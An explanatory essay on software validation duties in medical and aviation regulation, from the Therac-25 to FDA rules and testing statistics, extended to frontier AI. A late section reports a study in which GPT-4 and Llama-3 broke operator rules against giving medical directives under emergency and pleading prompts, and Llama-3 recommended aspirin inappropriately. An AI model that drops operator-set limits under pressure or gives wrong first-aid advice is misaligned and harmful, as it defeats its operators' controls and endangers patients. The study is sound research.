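# Validation and record-keeping duties for safety-critical software, and their counterparts for frontier AI

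## Who must prove that software is safe, and to whom

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. Radiotherapy machines, commercial aircraft and nuclear power plants depend on it. Where the law regulates such products, it usually requires the maker to prove with objective evidence that the finished software meets its users' needs and suits its intended use, and to keep records of the tests and studies that supply this evidence. Engineers and regulators call the work of producing the evidence validation.

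The United States has had a system for reviewing medical devices before sale since 1976. Who must prove what, and to whom, varies a great deal among devices. Some makers must convince a government agency before they sell anything. Others need the agreement of an independent assessment body, or only have to keep their evidence on file, where an inspector may read it years later, if at all. Legislators have recently proposed, and in some places enacted, related duties for developers of the largest AI models.

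### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought to market in late 1982, is one of the most widely cited failures of safety-critical software. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of the overdose or its complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from regulators' files, letters and lawsuit depositions. The machine treated patients with either an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe concentration, or X-rays, which required a beam current about a hundred times greater. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path. On the older Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that block the beam when something is out of place) guarded against a mismatch. AECL left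 most of that job on the Therac-25 to software. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program needed about eight seconds to set the magnets and stopped checking for edits early in that interval, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of 202 requested, along with a "Malfunction 54" that the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with around 200 for a normal single treatment. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. A counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and on those passes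 the program skipped its check of the turntable.

AECL had little evidence that any of this software worked. One programmer had written it over several years, partly from routines for earlier machines, and had left little documentation. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the assumption that testing had reduced them, yet it gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, with no justification. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a test plan in 1986, AECL replied that no single plan or report existed, because its staff had exercised the hardware and software separately and together over many years. Its quality assurance manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then conceded under questioning that he meant hours of use. In 1987 he told them that AECL had tested its repairs but had not documented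 the tests. The Therac-20 had the same editing bug as the machine in Tyler. The bug tripped fuses and breakers but hurt nobody, because the Therac-20 still had hardware protection. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, and that fixing one bug at a time will not make the system safe.

### From design to sale

Before the Therac-25 went on sale, FDA required only a premarket notification, in which AECL had to establish that the machine was substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to a product already on the market. A large share of devices still reach the market this way.

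FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* describes three risk classes, which determine what a maker must submit before selling a device. Most class I devices, which are under the lightest control, need no submission. Most class II devices need a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after its section number in the statute. The maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and may not sell it until FDA sends a letter agreeing. The existing device must have been on the market before 28 May 1976 or be one that FDA has itself found equivalent, so a long chain of comparisons can separate a new device from the original. Most class III devices, which pose a significant risk of illness or injury, need premarket approval, for which the maker must submit clinical data supporting its claims. If gathering those data means trying a risky device on patients, FDA and a review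 board at the institution must first approve the study.

Besides making the submission, a device maker must run a quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products, and FDA inspects manufacturing sites to check whether it follows them. Once the device is in use, the maker must report certain malfunctions and any deaths or serious injuries to which the device may have contributed. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) stresses that Congress meant review before sale and control afterwards to work together, and the Therac-25 illustrates why. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital, where an earlier patient had unexplained burns, that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although there had been at least two. At the time, manufacturers and importers had to report problems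 but hospitals did not, and Leveson and Turner cite a congressional audit office's finding that FDA learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to health-care facilities in 1990.

The European Commission's proposal to revise the EU's device regulations describes four risk classes, based on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks. According to the German regulator BfArM, the manufacturer determines the risk itself, and the resulting class largely determines which conformity assessment procedure applies. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Conformity assessment* defines this as an evaluation of whether the device complies with the regulatory requirements. The manufacturer of a low-risk device may carry out the assessment alone, but for riskier devices it must involve a notified body, an independent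 third party that checks compliance. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. So a European maker of a risky device deals first with a designated outside assessor, while an American maker deals with the agency. Very few notified bodies existed when the current European regulations took effect, and the Commission acknowledges that the shortage delayed assessments before sale.

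### Statute, regulation, standard, guidance

When people say a company "has to" validate its software, they may mean any of four kinds of text, which differ in who writes them and what happens to a company that ignores them. The duty to validate a device's design involves all four.

The highest authority is a statute, the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, which lets the health secretary issue rules on good manufacturing practice. Those rules may cover "pre-production design validation", which includes a process for assessing how a device performs but excludes an evaluation of its safety or effectiveness. That evaluation belongs to the premarket routes. The provision allows the government to require validation but does not itself require manufacturers to validate anything. Under the provision, the resulting rules should match international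 quality standards as far as practicable.

FDA used the power to write a regulation. The current text, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), took effect on 2 February 2026. Makers of all class II and class III devices must follow its requirements for design and development. Most class I makers are exempt, but the first of the few exceptions is "Devices automated with computer software", so even a low-risk device falls under the design rules if software controls it. Failure to comply with any applicable requirement makes the device legally "adulterated", and both the device and the people responsible are then open to enforcement. A maker with no documented quality system is in breach even if its product is good and nobody has been hurt.

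For the content of the design requirements, though, the regulation refers to ISO 13485, a technical standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Such standards are ordinarily voluntary, but ISO 13485 binds American device makers because the regulation incorporates it by reference. According to FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), a maker preparing a submission may meet the legal requirement some other way if the standard has not been incorporated. IEC 62304, a standard for the life cycle of medical device software, is voluntary. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists it among the standards that the agency recognises and encourages makers to consider. Makers still have a reason to use a recognised standard, because those who declare that their device conforms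 to it can generally send FDA less supporting data. They must still keep the records behind the declaration, FDA may ask to see them, and a false declaration is a prohibited act.

The last kind of text is guidance, in which an agency explains how it interprets the rules. The most important guidance for software is FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which recommends, among other things, checking and testing software throughout its life instead of only at the end. Its opening page states that the document binds neither FDA nor the public. FDA's *Background*, on its guidance practices, sets the general policy that a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. A company that does so presumably takes on some extra work, since it has to explain why its own method is good enough.

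FDA noted in 2002 that, since 1978, its manufacturing rules had required validation of the software used to make devices. The explicit requirement to validate the software inside a device took effect only on 1 June 1997, ten years after the last Therac-25 overdose.

### Narrow products and general-purpose models

These duties fall on the company that makes the finished device. FDA's regulation lists software as a possible device component and exempts component makers, though it encourages them to consider the rules. Under FDA's 2002 guidance, a manufacturer that buys software off the shelf is responsible for establishing that the software works for the use in question. On their face, these rules would treat the developer of an AI model used in another company's diagnostic device as a component supplier that owes FDA no validation of its own.

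The arrangement makes sense for a narrow product, one with a single stated task and a describable range of inputs. The Therac-25 was narrow, since it only delivered radiation and its operator supplied a short list of settings. Even so, its testers missed an input that mattered, the speed at which a practised operator edits the screen.

A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Its developer cannot list everything users will ask of it or every system it will run in. The same editing bug was a nuisance in one radiotherapy machine and lethal in the next, which suggests that not knowing the system could matter a great deal.

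Recent US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to complete that many. The amount of computation used in training is a rough proxy for what a model can do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU sets lower thresholds and can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

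Lawmakers took up frontier models in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. According to CSIS, OpenAI itself was then calling for powerful models to be licensed. Lawmakers were concerned about harms including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. A model's size and advertised purpose don't reveal whether it could contribute to these harms, so someone has to test it and record the results. States acted while Congress had no framework, and concern in Washington revived in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

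Device law gives these lawmakers plenty to copy, but it developed around products that are narrow and fixed. A product is fixed if the software in use stays the same as the software the maker tested until the maker releases a change. A validation study can then test a definite object against a definite purpose, and its record can continue to describe what patients encounter. Which of the duties would still make sense for a product that is neither narrow nor fixed?

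## What validation means and how much testing can show

American medical device regulators distinguish verification from validation, because a program can match its specification in every detail and still be the wrong program for the patient. Many software engineers use the two terms interchangeably, and some textbooks treat verification, validation and testing as one activity.

### Verification, testing and validation

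Verification happens throughout development. In its 2002 guidance, FDA describes it as objective evidence that the output of a phase, such as a list of requirements, a design or a piece of code, meets every requirement set for that phase. Comparing a design with the requirements it should implement counts as verification, and so does reviewing code line by line, even though neither involves running the program.

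Testing is the kind of verification in which a tester runs the software with defined inputs under known conditions and compares the outcome with an expected result written down beforehand. FDA calls the expected result an essential element of a test case, because without it nobody can judge the outcome objectively. By that standard, the 2,700 hours of use that AECL counted for the Therac-25 were not testing, because use alone comes with no expected results.

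Validation is broader than verification. For FDA, it means confirming that the specifications fit the users' needs and the intended use, and that the software can meet its requirements consistently. Verification supplies most of the evidence about consistency. To check that the specifications fit the users, makers typically include trials with the people who will operate the product, in a simulated setting or at a customer's site. FDA adds that a maker cannot validate software without written requirements fixed in advance.

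An accident at Warsaw in September 1993 illustrates the difference. An Airbus A320 overran the runway after its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, trace part of the delay to a requirement that both main landing gear struts register the aircraft's weight before either system could deploy. The software met that requirement, so even a careful check of the code against it would not have revealed the problem.

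"Validation" has two other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. One is clinical validation, which tests whether a device's output is right about patients. Suppose a program measures the narrowing of an artery on a scan and warns of a stroke when the narrowing exceeds a certain threshold. Software validation can establish that the program measures correctly and that radiologists understand the warning. Whether patients above the threshold really have more strokes is a medical question that requires a study of patients. American law likewise leaves such questions to the premarket routes.

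In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model, choose settings and decide when to stop training. They keep another portion, the test set, untouched until the end. Because they pick the version that does best on the validation set, its score there tends to be too high. In FDA's terms, all of this is development. High "validation accuracy" therefore doesn't amount to validation in the regulatory sense, and a good score on the test set shows only that the model's answers match the labels in that data. Standards for testing medical devices that use machine learning are still being developed. A draft international standard, DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), was open for public comment in Germany from July to September 2026.

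### How the effort grows with the risk

FDA concedes in the 2002 guidance that a developer cannot test forever and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. It therefore asks developers to scale their effort to the software's complexity and the harm a failure could cause, regardless of the firm's size. Standards bodies have developed graded schemes based on the same idea.

IEC 62304, the voluntary standard for medical device software, has three safety classes. To assign one, the maker assumes that the software will fail and considers what harm could result despite protections outside the software. Software is class A if no unacceptable risk remains, class B if the remaining risk is of non-serious injury, and class C if it is of death or serious injury. A hardware interlock can therefore lower the class of a device's software. The Therac-25's makers had removed most of its hardware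 interlocks, and its software would have been class C under any interpretation of the standard.

For class A, the maker must write requirements and test the complete software system. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of the parts, separately and together. Class C adds a detailed design for every unit of code. These duties concern how carefully the maker builds and verifies the software. The standard does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software (IEC, 2006).

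A second edition has been in preparation for years. The Johner Institute, which follows the revision closely, wrote in July 2026 that the working group had dealt with almost 1,500 comments on a 2025 draft, was about to circulate another, and might not publish until 2029. The new edition would cover health software in general, including fitness apps. Slides by one of the experts involved, hosted by Qualio, list a simpler safety classification among the aims, so the three classes still apply for now but may change.

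DO-178C, the standard that airliner software normally follows, has five grades, which it calls software levels and engineers often call "design assurance levels". The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have, as determined in a safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
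| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision must go each way |
| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement must run at least once |
| D | Minor: slight extra workload or inconvenience | 26 | No requirement |
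| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Under the level A rule, for example, testers must try the decision "weight on the left strut and weight on the right strut" with both conditions true, then with only the left one false, then with only the right one false, to show that each condition affects the result. The logic behind the Warsaw overrun could have passed all three tests. FDA says more generally that testing all of a program's code does not show that all the necessary functions are present.

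FDA's most recent statement on scaling validation effort, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), covers only the software a manufacturer uses to make devices and run its quality system, such as programs that control an oven's temperature or log complaints. This includes AI tools when a manufacturer uses them for those purposes. It gives no recommendations for validating the software in the device itself, which the 2002 guidance still covers. FDA first issued the final text in September 2025 and reissued it on 3 February 2026, the day after the new quality regulation took effect.

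Manufacturers had asked FDA for clearer expectations and for a more iterative way to validate software that changes quickly. FDA responded that the burden of validation should be no greater than the risk requires. A software function is a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. One of FDA's examples is a system that automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should catch a mix-up, so the function is not a high process risk. It becomes one if the system also does the checking, because a mix-up could then reach a patient.

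For riskier functions, FDA suggests scripted tests, with step-by-step cases and a result for each. For the others, a tester may explore the software freely and write a short summary. FDA gives an example record for a spreadsheet that graphs defects. The record includes the version, the tester, the date and five things the tester tried. Typing text into a number field produced an error, so the manufacturer added a rule that accepts only numbers, and the retest passed. The record would fit on a page. FDA also prefers system logs to screenshots and paper copies of results that the software already stores. A low-risk function still needs a record of its intended use, its risk and the tester's conclusion, so FDA has mostly cut duplication and detail.

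### A dose limit, from hazard to record

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, but its steps follow FDA's 2002 guidance. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate a nurse sets. Suppose the nurse wants to give 5.0 milligrams of a strong painkiller an hour but misses the decimal point and enters a rate that delivers 50. The patient could stop breathing. In its risk analysis, the maker lists this hazard and rates the possible harm as death. If nothing outside the software would stop the infusion, the software is class C.

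The team then writes a requirement that can be tested. The pump must not start an infusion above the limit stored for the selected drug, here 10 milligrams an hour, and must display that limit when it blocks an infusion. "The pump shall prevent overdoses" would be useless as a requirement, because nobody could say what counts as passing. The team numbers the hazard and the requirement and links them to each other, to the routine that checks the rate against the limit, and to the tests. Engineers call these links traceability. They let a reviewer spot a hazard that has no requirement or a requirement that has no test, and they let a programmer who later changes the routine find the tests to repeat.

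The pump accepts rates in millilitres an hour and works out the dose from the drug's concentration. At 2 milligrams per millilitre, the limit corresponds to 5 millilitres an hour. The tester prepares these cases:

| Programmed rate | Dose | Expected result | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.95 ml/h | 9.9 mg/h | Starts | Started |
| 5 ml/h | 10 mg/h | Starts | Started |
| 5.02 ml/h | 10.04 mg/h | Refuses, shows limit | **Started** |
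| 25 ml/h | 50 mg/h | Refuses, shows limit | Refused, showed limit |
| 2.5 ml/h, changed to 25 ml/h just before pressing start | 50 mg/h | Refuses, shows limit | Refused, showed limit |

Three of the five cases sit close to the limit because, as Daniels and Tudor note, software errors are more likely at the edges of a permitted range. The last is included because an operator's fast typing triggered a fault in the Therac-25. The team sets the acceptance criterion before anyone runs the tests. All five cases must give the expected result in each of 20 repetitions, and a scale under the end of the tube must register no fluid when the pump rejects an entry.

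The third case fails because the software rounded the dose to one decimal place for the display and then compared the rounded figure with the limit. An extra 0.04 milligrams of this drug would hurt nobody, but the requirement has no exception for small excesses, and the same rounding error might matter for another drug. FDA recommends that makers log, classify, review and resolve errors before release. The programmers change the routine to compare the exact figure, and the tester repeats all five cases along with the other tests that involve rounding. The record then includes the versions of the software and of the drug list, the pump's serial number, each input with its expected and observed result, the failure and its correction, the tester's name and the date, and the reviewer's conclusion.

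So far the team has only done verification. To validate the limit, it puts nurses in a mock ward with other patients and ringing alarms. Suppose the pump refuses a rate, and several nurses respond by selecting the menu option "other drug", which has no limit, and entering the same rate again. The software has met its requirement every time, but the simulated patient still gets 50 milligrams an hour. Repeating the five tests a thousand times would not have exposed this problem, and to fix it the team has to change the requirement.

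### What a clean run of tests proves

The pump's maker may also want to know how often the function will fail in use. To estimate this, testers can use what FDA calls statistical testing, in which they generate large numbers of random inputs in the proportions they expect in use and count the failures. Everyone hopes for no failures, but that result is harder to interpret.

Let *p* be the probability that the software fails on any one test. If the tests are independent, the probability that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely, so the run puts an upper limit on *p*. For the usual 95 percent bound, set the probability of the clean run at 5 percent and solve:

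(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

At 95 percent confidence, *n* tests without a failure support a claimed failure rate of no more than about 3/*n*. Three hundred such tests therefore support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 100, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. For software that runs continuously, *n* is the number of hours in operation, and showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires some 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table with the same figures from an annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Raising the confidence to 99 percent changes the 3 to 4.6. If a single failure occurs and the software is left unchanged, the 95 percent bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. If a programmer fixes the bug, the count for the new version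 starts again at zero.

The 95 percent figure means that software worse than the bound would produce a run this clean less than one time in twenty, not that the software has a 95 percent chance of meeting the target. To calculate that chance, an assessor must also state how plausible it was, before testing, that the program was bad.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from civil aviation, where some critical equipment has to meet it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a figure. Its target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average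 wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure would give only a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the debugging record. In an earlier experiment, a program had failed on 98 percent of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08 percent with six removed. They extended this trend and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the predicted failure rate was acceptable. The 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

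Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But programmers who work separately still tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

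Butler and Finelli did find that sufficient testing is feasible for very slow systems. If software receives one input a day in service and a tester can run one in a tenth of a second, a demonstration that would otherwise take a million years takes about 16 months. A flight control system gets ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Cheaper computing has since made long simulated campaigns more feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that these campaigns leave doubts about whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

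All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that one result does not affect the next, and that the software stays the same. Daniels and Tudor show how easily a program can violate these assumptions. Software that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. By the formula, its failure rate should be below about 1 in 11,700 hours, yet it fails the next day. Similarly, a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run will succeed 65,535 times and then certainly fail, so its results are not independent draws from a fixed probability. A counter bug of this kind led to the last Therac-25 overdose.

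Daniels and Tudor conclude that treating software runs like coin tosses is fundamentally flawed, except in special cases such as a simple interlock with no memory. This drew at least two replies. Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, defended the use of probability, and Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answered that the examples violate the model's conditions. Ladkin is right about the mathematics, because four years without a 29 February are not a representative sample of the calendar and the formula doesn't apply to them. But a practical problem remains, since a tester who knew that leap days mattered would have tested one, and the formula can't identify conditions that nobody thought of.

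Other researchers have tried to build doubt about the independence of tests into the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the protection system of a nuclear power plant and let the assessor be more or less sceptical about independence. They found that assuming independence can make the result "extremely optimistic". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long run without failures can even undermine confidence, since it might mean that the procedure for generating tests never reaches the inputs that fail. A few failures can then be reassuring, presumably because they show that the tests can reach such inputs. In either case, the assessor needs evidence from outside the test results.

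### Evidence about the development process

Regulators have responded by asking how the manufacturer works as well as what the tests found. FDA warns manufacturers against trying to "test quality into" finished code, and points out that testing that finds no errors may have been superficial. It therefore recommends reviews, design documents and traceability from the start of a project. Aviation relies on process even more heavily. DO-178C prescribes how developers must specify, review and test software, but states that meeting a software level does not imply any particular failure rate, so even Level A does not imply a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

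Littlewood and Strigini have objected to this since 1993, when they published a paper that reached much the same result about testing as Butler and Finelli's paper of that year. They also examined the other available arguments, including good engineering practice, and found that each fell well short of what the most critical systems required. They later summed up the aviation standard as requiring a very low failure probability, accepting that nobody can prove it, and then certifying by some other, insufficient method. Following good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable product. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help, and no agreement among users of IEC 61508 about what compliance entitles a maker to claim. They would rather regulators admit the uncertainty, and then either set a more modest target, at least for a system's early years,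 or keep the system out of service.

The usual reply is that airliners do not crash for this reason. Daniels and Tudor write that about 27,000 commercial jets are in service, and that in nearly 30 years under DO-178C and its predecessor, no accident that destroyed an aircraft in passenger service has been attributed to software developed under these standards failing to implement its requirements. Strigini (2025) also describes scheduled air travel as remarkably safe, but asks how 10⁻⁹ went from being a requirement to being a fact.

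This record is impressive and probably the best evidence that a demanding process produces good code, but it falls some way short of proving 10⁻⁹. If each of those jets flies a plausible 2,500 hours a year, the fleet needs about 44 years to accumulate 3 billion hours, and it was much smaller in the 1990s. Those hours are also spread over many different programs. The claim covers only failures to implement requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software did what its requirements specified and pushed the nose fully down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor regard requirements as the main weakness, so even defenders of process evidence are mainly vouching for verification.

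Littlewood and Strigini suggest a better way to use process evidence. Reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, so they support a claim about the probability that a program has no faults. A fault-free program never fails, however long it runs. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that a program is fault-free, and tests indicate that if it does have a fault, it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, which is a hundred times lower than the tests alone could support. Justifying the 99 percent would take records of how often careful development produces fault-free software. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting even the most basic of these records, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false.

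## Intended use: what software is validated against

Suppose the infusion pump in the dose-limit example has passed every check, including the mock ward and a long series of tests without a failure. A home-care company then buys the same pump for families, who will set the rate at night with no nurse in the house. The code is identical, but nobody has validated the pump for this use, because all the evidence came from trained staff on a ward. A product is validated for a stated use. The maker has to specify what the product is for, who will operate it, on which patients and in what setting. A change to any of these can make part of the evidence irrelevant.

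### What counts as evidence of intent

eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use under American law as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators infer this intent from evidence, so a firm's own account of its intent does not settle the matter. The evidence includes labels, advertisements, statements by the firm's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances include the firm's knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose the firm neither labels nor advertises. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) quotes FDA as saying that it has long considered design relevant, even to whether a product is a medical device at all. For example, a retractable needle and a chamber for insulin would be strong evidence that a pen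 is intended for medical use.

Doctors often use devices "off label", for purposes FDA never reviewed. Under the rule, regulators may not infer that a firm intends such a use merely because the firm knows about it. But this exception covers only devices that are already legally on the market, and only use by health-care providers.

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, so intended use determines both whether FDA requires a firm to validate the product and what the firm must validate it against. Intended use also determines what the instructions must cover, because eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires instructions that a layperson can follow to use the device safely for its intended purposes.

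Article 2(12) of the EU Medical Device Regulation defines a device's "intended purpose" as the use for which it is intended according to the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional or sales material and clinical evaluation. All of this evidence comes from the manufacturer, and the definition does not list the device's design or the manufacturer's knowledge of how customers use it. On paper, a European manufacturer therefore has more control over its product's intended purpose than an American one. A disclaimer should also carry more weight in Europe, unless the manufacturer's own advertising contradicts it.

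### Foreseeable misuse and operating conditions

Users don't always follow the instructions, and device makers deal with this mainly through risk management. ISO 14971, the international standard on the subject, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the maker does not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The maker writes down the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards of both, and estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm. The maker reduces unacceptable risks by changing the design if possible, then by adding protective measures, and only then by warning the user, and checks that the measures work.

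The nurses who bypassed the dose limit by selecting "other drug" were misusing the pump in this sense. The maker must reduce the risk from this misuse to an acceptable level, but it does not have to show that the pump treats patients well when nurses use it this way. A warning label telling nurses not to select "other drug" would be a poor way to reduce the risk.

Medical use is among the most foreseeable misuses of chatbots. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that studies health-care safety, ranked it first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. But device law requires a misuse analysis only from device makers. If a chatbot's intended use is not medical, device law does not require its developer to do this analysis, however predictable the medical questions are.

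Even developers who accept the duty may struggle to carry it out. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines models that a provider has adapted to one medical task, and argues that their general capabilities conflict with risk management under the EU regulation. This is presumably because an adapted model can still do most of what it could do before, so the list of foreseeable misuses has no obvious end.

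Developers of automated vehicles limit the conditions of use more explicitly. The engineering society SAE International defines an operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as road type, area, weather and time of day. A developer might restrict a shuttle to mapped streets in one district, in daylight, without snow, and below 40 kilometres an hour. It can then concentrate its tests on those conditions. At the higher levels of automation, the system must also bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue within the domain.

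This works because a vehicle can detect most of the limits. A map shows where the district ends, and a clock and a light sensor cover the rest. The task is also always driving, so the domain restricts only the conditions. With a language model, the task itself needs restricting, and telling when a conversation has moved from grammar to medicine takes judgment, which the model or a separate filter may get wrong.

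### One model in two products

A company could sell the same language model in two apps, one that makes users' drafts clearer and one that tells users what might be causing their symptoms. The writing aid is not a medical device, and a sensible validation would check that its edits preserve the author's meaning. The symptom checker is a device under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), because it gives medical recommendations to patients. The company needs to know whether people describe their symptoms adequately, whether the advice is right, and whether they understand when to go to hospital. Test results from the writing aid don't answer these questions, even though both apps use the same model.

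Suppose a user of the writing aid pastes in a message telling her manager she will be late because her chest has felt tight since breakfast and her left arm is numb. If the app only corrects the punctuation, it has done what its maker intended. Most people would want it to suggest calling an ambulance, but then it would be giving urgent medical advice.

The guidance mostly covers software for health professionals, which is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and individual test results. It must offer recommendations to a professional without directing the professional's judgment. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

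FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it again on 29 January. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the criteria, but FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. This exception covers, for example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA still oversees it, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

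FDA revised its policy on general wellness products on the same day. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will not focus its oversight on wellness products that measure, for example, blood glucose. The purpose still matters, because a glucose reading can count as wellness when it is for someone curious about the effect of breakfast, but not when it is for a diabetic deciding how much insulin to inject. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA issued both documents without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. FDA's commissioner presented the documents as a way to promote innovation in AI.

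### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

Developers of general chatbots commonly state that their products are not for medical advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model within such a limit. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as decision-support tools in a doctor's office. They also told the models that FDA had not authorised them, so they could support a professional but must not give specific diagnoses or directives, especially in an emergency.

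In each of five specialties, the researchers asked for preventive advice, then for help with an emergency such as cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran every sequence five times, then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from FDA's guidance added to the prompt. The table gives the share of responses that were device-like, meaning they broke the rules in the prompt. Each figure is based on 25 responses.

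| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final response) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the "desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The plea was barely necessary, since GPT-4 had already broken the rules in every emergency. The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama-3 displayed specific preventive advice four times and then replaced it with an apology. Even without those lapses, 25 independent responses with no failures would give an upper bound of about 11 percent on the failure rate. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

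Staying outside the definition of a device would not always make a model safer. For an overdose, GPT-4 advised calling the emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. A bystander needs that advice, and a model that withheld it for legal reasons would be more dangerous, even if its legal status were clearer. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which Llama-3 advises bystanders to give aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and overdose. Aspirin is not standard first aid for any of the three.

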